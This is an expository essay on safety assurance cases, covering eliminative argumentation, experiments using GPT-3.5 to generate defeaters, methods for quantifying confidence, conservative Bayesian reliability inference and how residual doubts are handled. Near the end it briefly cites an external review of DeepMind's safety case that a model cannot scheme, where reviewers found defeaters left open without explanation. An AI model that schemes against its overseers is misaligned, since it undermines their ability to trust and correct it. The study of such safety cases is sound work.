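Eliminative argumentation makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2020 paper by Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, of the Canadian consultancy Critical Systems Labs, as reporting its successful use on real systems. The firm later helped write a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from damage by its own beams. Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe the work in a 2023 experience report. Three engineers and a doctoral student took about three months to produce an argument with 509 entries, which they validated with CERN experts. *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation* (Rees, Casey and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with CERN staff, considers how the method could help choose performance indicators for the same system.

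Practitioners have also loosened the method. Its original form did not let authors support a claim with subclaims, but Diemert and colleagues found it useful to break complex claims into simpler ones. Their answer to the question of completeness is close to Rushby's. To defend a list of the ways a component could fail, for example, they would cite the experience of the people who compiled it and their systematic method. They accept that some doubt will remain, and want it disclosed to stakeholders in the case.

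These accounts, like BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, come from people who chose the method and used it themselves. The CERN figures show that a small team can apply it to a complex system in a few months. Testing whether it finds more faults than another method would require applying both to the same system.

### Language models

Thinking of objections takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried using language models. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and Lutz reported what they described as the first experiment. A slightly earlier paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), explored the model's understanding of defeaters but left empirical validation for later.

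Gohar and Lutz used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. They told it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the defeaters for one claim at a time, and gave it no examples or documents about the system. They tested it on 61 claims with 103 defeaters from the CERN case, and 6 claims with 20 defeaters from their team's own case for a drone battery. Two researchers compared the model's answers with the human analysts' defeaters.

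In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, or about 14%, and had particular trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one CERN claim concerns a safeguard that monitors a 10-megahertz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might falsely indicate that the beam could continue, but GPT-3.5 did not generate this defeater.

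People find such assumptions difficult too. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's term "unknown knowns" for presuppositions that people don't realise they are making. Žižek considers these a major source of error. GPT-3.5 was therefore weakest on the kind of objection that human reviewers may most need help with.

When Gohar and Lutz repeatedly asked for more defeaters in the battery case, the model produced five new ones that they judged feasible. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging something that repeatedly got in its way, such as birds, which attack drones quite often. The model also gave redundant and far-fetched answers, including objections about budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz don't report what proportion of its suggestions were useless, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

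In Assurance 2.0, even a weak objection blocks the top claim, so a tool that raised 200 false alarms about the robot's case could occupy its developers for weeks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first, since AI safety teams work under particular time pressure.

GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models of 2026, so its results are best read as a historical baseline. A current model might well identify the assumption about the 10-megahertz signal. But repeating the experiment with one would not be a reliable test, because the CERN case is public and the model's training data may include the analysts' defeaters.

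### Estimating what the search missed

No experiment of this kind can measure how complete a search is, because nobody has a full list of the true defeaters. Gohar and Lutz used the analysts' defeaters as the answer key, and the five new battery defeaters show that one of their keys was incomplete. A model could match every item on such a list and still miss a fatal flaw that the analysts also missed. A suggestion that isn't on the list may be a false alarm or a discovery, and somebody has to investigate which it is. Experimenters could plant faults in a case and count how many a model finds, but that would only measure how well it finds the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

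A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations offers a rough check. Suppose two teams search the robot's case separately. One finds 20 genuine defeaters and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters. If it also found half of all the defeaters, the total is

(20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25, so about five remain.

The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every defeater was equally easy to find. In practice, engineers with similar training tend to notice and miss the same problems, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would and the estimate is too low. If both teams found the same 20 defeaters, the formula would give a total of 20, implying that none were missing, even if neither team had thought about falling parcels. The same problem would arise with two language models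 trained on much the same text.

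## Putting numbers on confidence

An argument is either sound or not, so soundness doesn't measure how much confidence a sound case deserves. Suppose the parcel robot's developers ran 200 bench trials instead of 2,000. Assessors might still accept the evidence, but they should be less confident in the top claim. DO-178C also lets developers do less work on less critical aviation software. At its three highest levels, they must write both high-level and detailed requirements, which lets them check the code in two small steps. At the next level down, they need only the high-level ones. A team considering such a reduction would want to know how much less confident it should be in the top claim.

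Bloomfield and Rushby express this confidence as a probability for each claim, but they calculate it only after judging the argument sound. A calculation that combines dozens of probabilities can give a fairly high result even if it includes a subclaim that nobody believes. Checking soundness first removes such arguments, so the number only has to measure the strength of a case that people already accept. For a claim that rests directly on evidence, they use P(C given E), the probability of the claim given the evidence.

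These probabilities measure belief in a claim. Being 99% confident that the robot has no dangerous fault is different from claiming that it fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000. If a regulator sets a limit on failures, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating that limit in the top claim and arguing for it directly.

### The product and the sum of doubts

In a deductive step with side-claim W and subclaim S, the parent claim C must be true if W and S both are. C is therefore at least as probable as W and S together, and Bloomfield and Rushby use that as their estimate:

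P(C) ≈ P(W ∧ S) = P(W) × P(S given W)

Assessors usually estimate P(S), not P(S given W). Bloomfield and Rushby argue that anyone judging S already assumes W, because people have accepted every claim in a sound argument. If so, the two figures are the same, and confidence in the parent claim is the product of the confidence in its side-claim and in each of its subclaims.

The sum of doubts is more cautious. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. The conjunction of W and S fails only if at least one of them is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of their separate doubts:

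doubt(C) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S)

Further subclaims add further terms. This rule holds however the claims depend on one another.

For a decomposition with five subclaims and a side-claim, all at 0.90, the product is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Adding the six doubts of 0.10 gives 0.60, which leaves a confidence of 0.40. The two methods nearly agree when doubts are small, and with all six claims at 0.99 both give 0.94. A single weak claim lowers the result considerably. Five subclaims at 0.95 with a side-claim at 0.80 give 0.62 by the product and 0.55 by adding doubts. In the Manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby called confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and advised aiming for about the same high level in every claim.

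Confidence falls quickly as a case grows. The table shows this for an argument in which every step has three subclaims and a side-claim, and all the claims at the bottom have a confidence of 0.99. The figures come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who rounded at each level.

| Levels of argument | Claims at the bottom | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
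| 3 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.07 | 0 |

Under the product rule, each of the 256 claims in the largest argument would need a confidence of about 0.9996 for the top claim to reach 0.90, and few people could judge a claim that precisely.

The rules also leave out the structure of the argument. Under the product rule, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in everything at the bottom, so deleting a branch raises it. The robot's developers could increase their figure by removing the claim about battery fires. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the decomposition would then no longer be deductive, and the argument would have to change to become sound again. They also let people adjust the result of a step by hand. For example, the extra requirements at the higher levels of DO-178C need extra evidence, which lowers the product, although engineers trust two small steps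 more than one large step. A correction factor can rank the two small steps higher, but that ranking then depends on the judgement of whoever chose the factor.

Aircraft are much safer than such low figures suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a flight-control system repeats its calculations many times a second and has redundant parts, so it often corrects the effects of a small fault. Their general rules don't account for this.

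They still find the numbers useful for comparison, because the same pessimism affects every version of a case. Under the product rule, improving one claim from 0.90 to 0.95 raises confidence in the top claim by about 6%, while improving another from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by only 1%. A team can use this to decide where to direct its effort next, or to see how much confidence it would lose by cutting a test. The comparison is fair only between arguments of similar size, since a more detailed argument has more claims to multiply.

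### Claims that depend on one another

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the sum-of-doubts result and the product. The sum of doubts does give a lower limit, but the product is not an upper limit, as one of their own examples shows. An operating system has to keep programs from interfering with each other's timing and memory, and the same central component, the kernel, may enforce both. Suppose assessors are 90% confident in each claim, and both are true exactly when the kernel has no fault. The probability that both are true is then 0.90, whereas the product is 0.81 and the sum of doubts gives 0.80.

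The probability that several claims are all true can be as high as the probability of the least likely one. For the six claims at 0.90, it can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, and the product, 0.53, is one value in that range. Positive dependence is probably common in assurance cases, because many of the claims depend on the same team, tools and requirements. Confidence in the parent claim could be higher still, since that claim may be true even if one of its subclaims is false.

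In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. In their new method, the formula depends on why the claim was divided. The table uses their example of three subclaims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| Independent, and all needed | Product | 0.61 |
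| Each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional probabilities (here 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| They cover separate parts of the problem, equally important | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest value | 0.90 |
| They support the same claim in independent ways | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The last row corrects an obvious fault in the old rules, under which more evidence could only lower confidence. Suppose engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. The engineers must then multiply 99.5% by their confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the total is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

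The same three inputs give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of formula can matter more than the estimates. The average is also questionable. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for decomposition over hazards, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In their example, the subclaims have confidence 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 and weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, for an average of 0.905. But if a system is safe only when it deals with all the hazards, the probability that it is safe cannot exceed 0.80. The average is instead the probability that the system deals with one hazard picked at random in proportion to risk.

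### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A Bayesian belief network models dependence explicitly. Its nodes represent uncertain facts, its arrows show which facts influence others, and each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that influence it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to examine software testing. The program and the test oracle both come from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can produce both a faulty program and an oracle that passes it. They calculate that an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the team first checks that the specification is testable. The probabilities they list actually give about 14% and 8%. The check helps in both cases, but the discrepancy shows how hard it is to spot an error in even a small network. They admit that they "plucked" the inputs "from the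 air", and value the exercise because it makes people think about how claims depend on one another. An assurance argument doesn't record these dependencies, so somebody has to draw the network by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this only for steps where the dependencies are complex.

Dempster–Shafer theory is designed for incomplete evidence. An assessor might assign 0.6 to "the stop software is prompt" and 0.1 to "it is slow", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The claim that the software is prompt then has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief that it is slow. A single probability would not show the gap between the two. Rules of combination merge judgements from several sources, but researchers have proposed many rules, which can give different results. Subjective logic is a related approach that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Towards a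 compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses it to calculate confidence through a whole argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby find these theories plausible for judging evidence but not for the reasoning above it. In their view, methods built on these theories are meant to judge soundness, weigh objections and measure strength all at once. Effort is another obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) models how much work three methods require as arguments grow. Certus, the language that treats the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree, needed less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, although its worst case was the most complex.

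### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested whether 12 published techniques give sensible answers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. The researchers first tried to reproduce each technique's worked example. They then changed the example while keeping its original weights and rules as far as possible, so that an odd choice of settings could not explain a bad result.

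They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore overstate the finding when they write that all 12 failed.

The most common failure was that strong evidence hid weak evidence. Graydon and Holloway took the two-hazard argument that came with one Dempster–Shafer technique and extended it to 21 hazards. The technique rated the support for the top claim at 0.80. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, the rating fell only to 0.77, which the technique still treated as acceptable. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the rating dropped to 0.08.

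One technique, based on Bayesian networks, used the example of a system that is safe because its developers have eliminated two hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Another technique rated a hazard log's trustworthiness partly on whether information about the staff's competence was available. Evidence of incompetence counts as such information, so a log compiled by one incompetent engineer and checked by another could get a very high rating.

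Only two of the techniques had any empirical support. One was supported by an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other by a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without much stronger evidence, nobody should rely on these techniques when deciding whether to deploy a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a good answer to the hazard-list example. They reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject the worst examples before calculating anything, since no assessor would accept a hazard list with a 0.1% chance of being complete. Their new method also multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and about 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

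Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and rely on the soundness check to catch it. That is less convincing when assessors have accepted the weak subclaim. Suppose a case has 20 equally weighted hazards, with confidence of 0.99 in 19 subclaims and 0.70 in the other. If assessors have accepted that subclaim, the average is 0.98, although the chance that the system deals with every hazard is at most 0.70. A reader will notice the problem only by looking at the individual figures.

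Weighting subclaims by risk partly solves the relabelling problem. Two equally weighted subclaims at 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725. If the author splits the first into ten parts, each still at 0.95, and weights all eleven subclaims equally, the average rises to 0.91. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, but risk weighting is a better answer because the ten parts then share the original weight and the average stays at 0.725. However, somebody has to estimate the weights, and splitting a subclaim can still change the average when the weights are equal.

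Graydon and Holloway mainly asked for evidence that different assessors get similar figures, that harmless differences between arguments don't change the result much, and that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples instead of this evidence. They use the numbers only to supplement a judgement about deployment. But a team still relies on the calculation if it cuts testing because the calculated loss of confidence is small.

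### From absence of faults to rare failures

The top claim of a software case often amounts to saying that the system has no fault that could cause a critical failure. Regulators want to know how often it will fail. Let p be the confidence that the system has no such fault, and f the probability that it fails on a given demand if it does have one. A demand may be a flight, an hour of operation or a call on a reactor's shutdown system. A system without faults never fails, so the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is

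pfd = f × (1 − p)

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators in effect set p, the probability that a system has no faults, to 0. They demanded enough random testing to show that f, the probability that a faulty system fails, was below one in 1,000. If they had accepted a p of 0.9, testing to one in 100 would have given the same probability of failure on demand at much lower cost. Aviation rules seem to assume instead that a faulty system will certainly fail, so f is 1. Meeting the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would then require a p of at least 0.999999999, which is not credible.

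A different calculation avoids the problem. The probability of surviving n independent demands without failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't change. If p is 0.9, the system has at least a 90% chance of never failing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, compare this with the usual approach for a system that will face 10,000 demands. Using failure rates alone, engineers would have to show a pfd of one in 100,000 or better to be 90% sure of no accident. A 90% probability that the system has no faults gives at least the same assurance.

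This may satisfy the aviation rule, which requires that no catastrophic failure be expected in the life of an aircraft type. But a regulator who approves ten types on this basis should expect one of them to have a critical fault. If that fault caused a failure on 1% of flights, the result would be disastrous. So the regulator also needs evidence about f, and the obvious source is past flights without a failure.

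### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' theorem can combine p with a record of r past demands without failure, but it normally needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely each value of f was before anyone saw the record. Experts have little basis for choosing one, because few have seen many critical systems fail and so they have had little feedback on such judgements. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid the choice by finding the prior that gives the worst prediction.

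They prove that the worst prior puts all the probability of a fault on a single failure rate, q. The chance of surviving n more demands is then

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r + n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

The numerator is the probability of surviving both the past and future demands, and the denominator is the probability of surviving the past ones. If q is close to 0, a faulty system will hardly ever fail. If q is close to 1, a faulty system would already have failed, so the clean record shows there is no fault. The worst value lies in between, where the fault is rare enough not to have caused a failure so far but common enough to cause one later.

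For example, take a p of 0.9, 1,000 past flights without failure and 10,000 flights to come. The worst q is about one in 4,000. A system with that fault had a 78% chance of surviving the first 1,000 flights, but only about a 6% chance of surviving all 11,000. The result is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.064) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.78) ≈ 0.93

Only the ratio of past to future use matters, not the number of flights. The formula gives these worst-case chances of a future without failure:

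| Past use without failure | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| One tenth of future use | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equal to future use | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Ten times future use | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

A short record of past use adds only a little assurance, and most of it still comes from p. When p is 0.9 and past use is a tenth of future use, the record reduces the worst-case chance of a failure from 10% to 7%.

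The rules for combining confidence can't reliably supply p. Bloomfield and Rushby say p must exceed 0.9 for useful conclusions, and that their 2024 rules may not produce a value that high. They expect people to judge the case as a whole instead. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating p from the record of earlier products from the same process, or from the proportion of faults that a verification method is known to catch. Nobody can be sure that an earlier product had no faults, however long it ran without trouble, so they extend the method to products whose probability of failure is very close to zero rather than exactly zero.

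The prediction is also conservative only for the question it was built to answer. After one successful demand, a prior with q close to 1 implies that the system is almost certainly free of faults, even though the prior itself seems pessimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against reusing their worst case to support other claims. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general version of the problem that allows for past failures, and likewise describes this conservatism as relative.

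A further assumption is that demands are independent. If all the robot's trips so far were on dry days, 1,000 of them may be weak evidence about wet ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) stud ​ies a nuclear protection system and finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Its version of the method lets assessors include doubts about independence in the calculation.

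### The argument for certifying aircraft

Testing alone would take about a billion hours to show that an airliner meets its safety requirement, and flight tests may provide only 1,000 flights. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 150 million flights by 2019. A thousand flights add almost nothing to a prediction over a lifetime of that many flights, even with a p of 0.9.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a regulator doesn't need that prediction at the start, when few aircraft are flying. It needs confidence only in, say, the next six months. If those months pass without a critical failure, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger. In the example above, 1,000 test flights support a prediction about the next 10,000. The combined 11,000 flights then support a prediction about the next 110,000, and after five such stages the fleet has made about 160 million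 flights. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this "bootstrapping" for driverless cars.

Each stage has a worst-case risk of 7%, but the chance of a critical failure over the whole life of the type is at most 10%, because p is 0.9. The stage risks can't be added to give 35%, because each worst case assumes a different failure rate for the same possible fault, and the fault can have only one failure rate.

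If a fault does appear, the aviation system is supposed to limit the damage. Airlines report incidents, investigators examine them, and the regulator orders repairs or grounds the fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery problems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying. They believe the whole argument is the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification has worked. But it is an explanation after the fact, and they don't test it by predicting the record of new aircraft types.

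The argument depends on honest reporting at every stage. A concealed incident counts as a flight without failure, and a developer who hides a design problem makes p too high from the start. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the Boeing 737 MAX as an apparent counterexample. Design faults in its MCAS flight-control system caused fatal crashes, and the regulator grounded the fleet in 2019. They respond that Boeing followed neither the spirit nor the letter of the safety requirements, that oversight was weak, and that their methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

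A p of 0.9 allows for one faulty type in ten, so a single faulty type doesn't contradict it. But a regulator has to choose a value for p before knowing whether the developer has been honest, so blaming the safety culture doesn't fully defend the argument. An estimate of p should therefore account for the chance that the people who produced or checked the evidence did not do their jobs properly.

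## Residual doubts and the decision to deploy

Developers could investigate the parcel robot for years and still have doubts about it. Under Assurance 2.0, they can finish the case once they have refuted each defeater or knowingly accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument complete when each branch ends in evidence, an assumption, a finished subcase or a residual doubt.

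Assessors then ignore the residual doubts when they judge whether the argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this looks odd, because people become confident that a system has no faults by setting aside doubts that might reveal one. They justify it on the grounds that the risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences, is insignificant. In 2024, they added that people may be wrong to call a doubt residual, so developers must consider how likely that mistake is and its worst possible consequence.

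### Three ways the top claim can be false

If every step of an argument is deductive and every premise is true, the top claim must be true. (This assumes that software has already caught any invalid argument.) So if the top claim is false, at least one of three things has gone wrong:

- **A step was not deductive.** Engineers design a system to withstand two faults because past missions never had more, and then it meets a third.
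- **The evidence misled.** A static analyser warns of a possible error in the code, and a reviewer wrongly dismisses the warning as a false alarm.
- **A justification did not apply.** The robot's developers justify a step by citing a theory of timing trials that specialists wrote for single-core processors, but the robot's processor has several cores.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the corresponding doubts deductiveness doubts, evidential doubts and interior doubts. To see how they combine, let C be the top claim and split the probability that it is false into three parts:

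P(C false) = P(C false, and some step is not deductive)
+ P(C false, all steps are deductive, but some premise is false)
+ P(C false, all steps are deductive, and all premises are true)

The last part is zero. The first cannot exceed the probability that some step is not deductive. The second cannot exceed the probability that some premise is false, which is at most the probability of misleading evidence plus the probability of a justification that doesn't apply. Therefore

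P(C false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

where each term on the right is the probability that at least one doubt of that kind is correct. If these are 1%, 2% and 0.5% for the robot, the chance that its top claim is false is at most 3.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same inequality by a longer route. Their derivation uses joint probabilities in places where it needs conditional ones, but the result is correct.

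Like the sum of doubts used for confidence, this limit is cautious and doesn't require the doubts to be independent. But it covers only recorded doubts, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it holds if people have correctly identified all the doubts. If the robot's developers have overlooked a hazard, the true figure could be far above 3.5%, and the calculation wouldn't show it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds a fourth category, contextual doubt, for conditions outside the developer's control. The third fault could also belong in this category. The inequality doesn't need another term for contextual doubt, because a wrong assumption about the surroundings already makes a step or a premise fail. The category is still useful because it suggests a different remedy, monitoring the system in operation.

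Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to deal with the third fault by attaching a defeater to the step. Authors could instead assume that there will never be more than two faults and attach a probability to that assumption, but the concern would be harder to see. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to record small, systematic doubts about evidence separately. If a team instead lowered its confidence slightly in every claim that depends on a dismissed warning, nobody might notice how many reductions it had made.

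Assurance 2.0 allows an interior doubt to remain only when a reviewer accepts the step but finds its written justification unconvincing. If the reviewer suspects that the step is wrong, as with the multi-core processor, somebody must investigate. The two situations can be hard to tell apart, because a weak justification may be the first sign of a wrong step.

### How serious a doubt may be

Bloomfield and Rushby grade residual doubts by comparing their risk with a "threshold for concern":

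| Grade | Risk | What the developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold. | Eliminate it or reduce its risk. It cannot remain as a residual doubt. |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. | Keep count of these doubts and judge them together. |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of the same kind stay below the threshold. | Nothing more. An example is a set of warnings about coding style. |

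A class of minor doubts is "manageable" and may remain in the finished case if the developers keep its combined risk below the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter in their two-page summary, where they tell developers to eliminate all but the negligible risks.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a minor doubt is a static-analysis warning that a person has dismissed. An analyser issues a warning wherever it cannot prove that the code is free of a certain error. Many warnings are false alarms, so people have to review them, and they may dismiss a real error by mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby write of the remaining doubts that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100".

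As an invented example, suppose the robot's developers will tolerate one failure in 500,000 hours from this source, and each dismissed warning would cause a failure once in 10 million hours if it were a real bug. In the worst case, the reviewers were wrong every time. Ten dismissed warnings would then cause about one failure in a million hours, which is acceptable, but a hundred would cause about one in 100,000 hours, which is too many.

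In practice, nobody knows how often an unidentified bug would cause a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the best available approach may be to collect statistics on how reliably people review warnings. Suppose one warning in 50 is a real bug, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the real ones. Each dismissed warning then has about a 0.1% chance of being a real bug. With ten dismissed warnings, the chance that at least one is real is about 1%, and with a hundred it is almost 10%. A regulator who wanted 90% confidence that the software had no faults could not accept a hundred dismissed warnings, because they would leave almost no room for any other doubt. The developers would need a better theorem prover that could settle more warnings automatically, or a different kind of analysis of the same code.

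Bloomfield and Rushby apply the "manageable" test to one class of doubts at a time. Several classes could each pass and still exceed the threshold together, so it would be safer to add up the risk across all of them, as the inequality does with probabilities. They don't say who should set the threshold or how high it should be. For now, they leave the threshold and the grading to "best-efforts expert review" and hope that historical data and conservative modelling will eventually help.

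### The sentencing statement

The developers write the assurance case, but an assessor writes the sentencing statement, which records the final judgement on it. Assessors don't rebuild the case. They review it, and may commission independent analyses that lead to changes. The statement begins with one of three verdicts: the system is adequately safe, it is unsafe, or the case is insufficient to make a judgement. The assessor then gives reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest headings under which the assessor would confirm that they:

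- understand the context of the decision and how critical it is;
- understand the system;
- find a clear thread of reasoning from the evidence to the claim;
- have judged whether the evidence is sufficient;
- have actively explored doubts;
- have identified what evidence could disprove the case;
- have considered and addressed biases and fallacies.

The heading about disproof applies the same test as the measures of evidential weight. If an assessor cannot name any result that would have changed the verdict, the tests could not have counted against the system, so passing them gives little reason to believe the claim. For the robot, the assessor might write that one bench trial with a delay of more than 0.15 seconds would have refuted the claim about the stop software, and that the log contains none. The assessor could add that if the robot ever travels more than 1.05 metres after detecting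 somebody, the calculation of its stopping distance is wrong. The robot's operators then know which observation should make them reopen the decision.

In slides for a panel in May 2024, Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, separates two questions that an assessor has to answer: how confident am I in the claim, and what is the impact on the decision? The second depends on how wrong the assessor could be and how much that would matter. Bloomfield illustrates this with a formula for a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd):

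expected pfd = confidence × target pfd + (1 − confidence) × worst pfd

Here "confidence" is the assessor's confidence that the system meets its target, and "worst pfd" is an upper limit on the pfd if it doesn't. Suppose the target for a reactor's shutdown system is one failure in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 95% confident that the system meets it. If the worst pfd is one in 10, the expected pfd is about 0.006, six times the target. If a limit on how badly the system can fail reduces the worst pfd to one in 100, the expected pfd falls to about 0.0015. Achieving the same reduction through a stronger case alone would require about 99.5% confidence. Limiting the damage from a wrong judgement can therefore be more practical than removing the last few doubts. Bloomfield warns against reducing the decision to bargaining over a single number, and sees such calculations as a way to explore trade-offs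 rather than settle the decision.

An assessor could also fill in every heading without understanding the system. People tend to believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it step by step. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield therefore proposes extending the sentencing statement into a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which developers as well as decision makers set out what they understand and why it is enough for the decision. Reviewers might have to retell the argument as a story, spot a plausible but flawed piece of machine-written reasoning, or defend the case without their software. Bloomfield has yet to test these preliminary proposals in trials.

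### When it is reasonable to stop

Indefeasibility is meant to be a stopping rule, but nobody can know whether an unknown objection remains. In the Manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this means that no case is ever indefeasible. Under their later wording, people need only be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. A team can meet that standard and still be wrong about the doubts that remain.

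Rushby notes a similar idea in the work of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who defined truth as what endless investigation would lead people to believe. Developers have to stop after months or years, so they are predicting what further investigation would find. Rushby would support that prediction with the track record of the hazard-analysis method, but he also says assurance depends on being able to know and list every possible contingency. He thinks this is possible for conventional aircraft, whose designers can make conservative choices to keep them predictable. He is less sure about self-driving cars on busy roads, and suggests collecting and evaluating some of the evidence while the system is running.

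A method's past record is also weak evidence about a kind of failure that has never happened. *Understanding* discusses the philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that people first try to fit unprecedented events into familiar categories. Bloomfield suggests designing some defeaters to resist this tendency, but has not yet worked out how.

Another objection is that developers can label an unsolved problem an "accepted residual doubt". For example, the robot cannot stop in time if a jogger runs towards it. Its developers could slow the robot down or fit a scanner with a longer range. Or they could record the problem as a minor residual doubt, and it would no longer block the top claim. The software cannot check whether they accepted the doubt because the risk was small or because the problem was expensive to fix.

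Bloomfield and Rushby reply that accepting a doubt must be a conscious decision, recorded in the case, and that a competent assessor must then review it. If joggers use the paths every morning, the assessor should grade the doubt as significant and refuse to let it remain. This is reasonable because every important decision about safety leaves some doubt, and a recorded doubt is easier to challenge than a hidden one. But it depends on the assessor knowing about the joggers, being independent enough to refuse, and being good at finding faults in a case. Only experiments on reviewers can establish how good they are at finding faults.

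Rushby distinguishes two kinds of doubt. A doubt is "graduated" if the evidence is sound but limited, as when testers could always run more tests. It is "noetic" if something is wrong or missing that undermines the evidence altogether, as when the testers may have tested a different version of the software. He recommends that developers manage graduated doubts and eliminate noetic ones. An assessor could apply the same rule to residual doubts and refuse to accept any that, if correct, would make the evidence worthless.

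Assessors can also guard against the developers' optimism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that they estimate the residual risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate. Its reviewers could not compare estimates because the developer had left defeaters open without explaining why the risks were acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby hope that their methods will make assessments "independent of the vagaries of individual assessors". That seems too optimistic while experts still choose the threshold and assign the grades, and Rushby had earlier called the final decision to accept a case "a purely human judgment". Two competent assessors could read the same entry about joggers and disagree about whether to deploy the robot. They could at least tell from the written record whether they disagreed about how often people jog on the site,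 how badly a collision would hurt them, or how much risk is acceptable. They could settle the first of these disagreements by counting joggers.

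## Software tools and their use on aircraft and drone software

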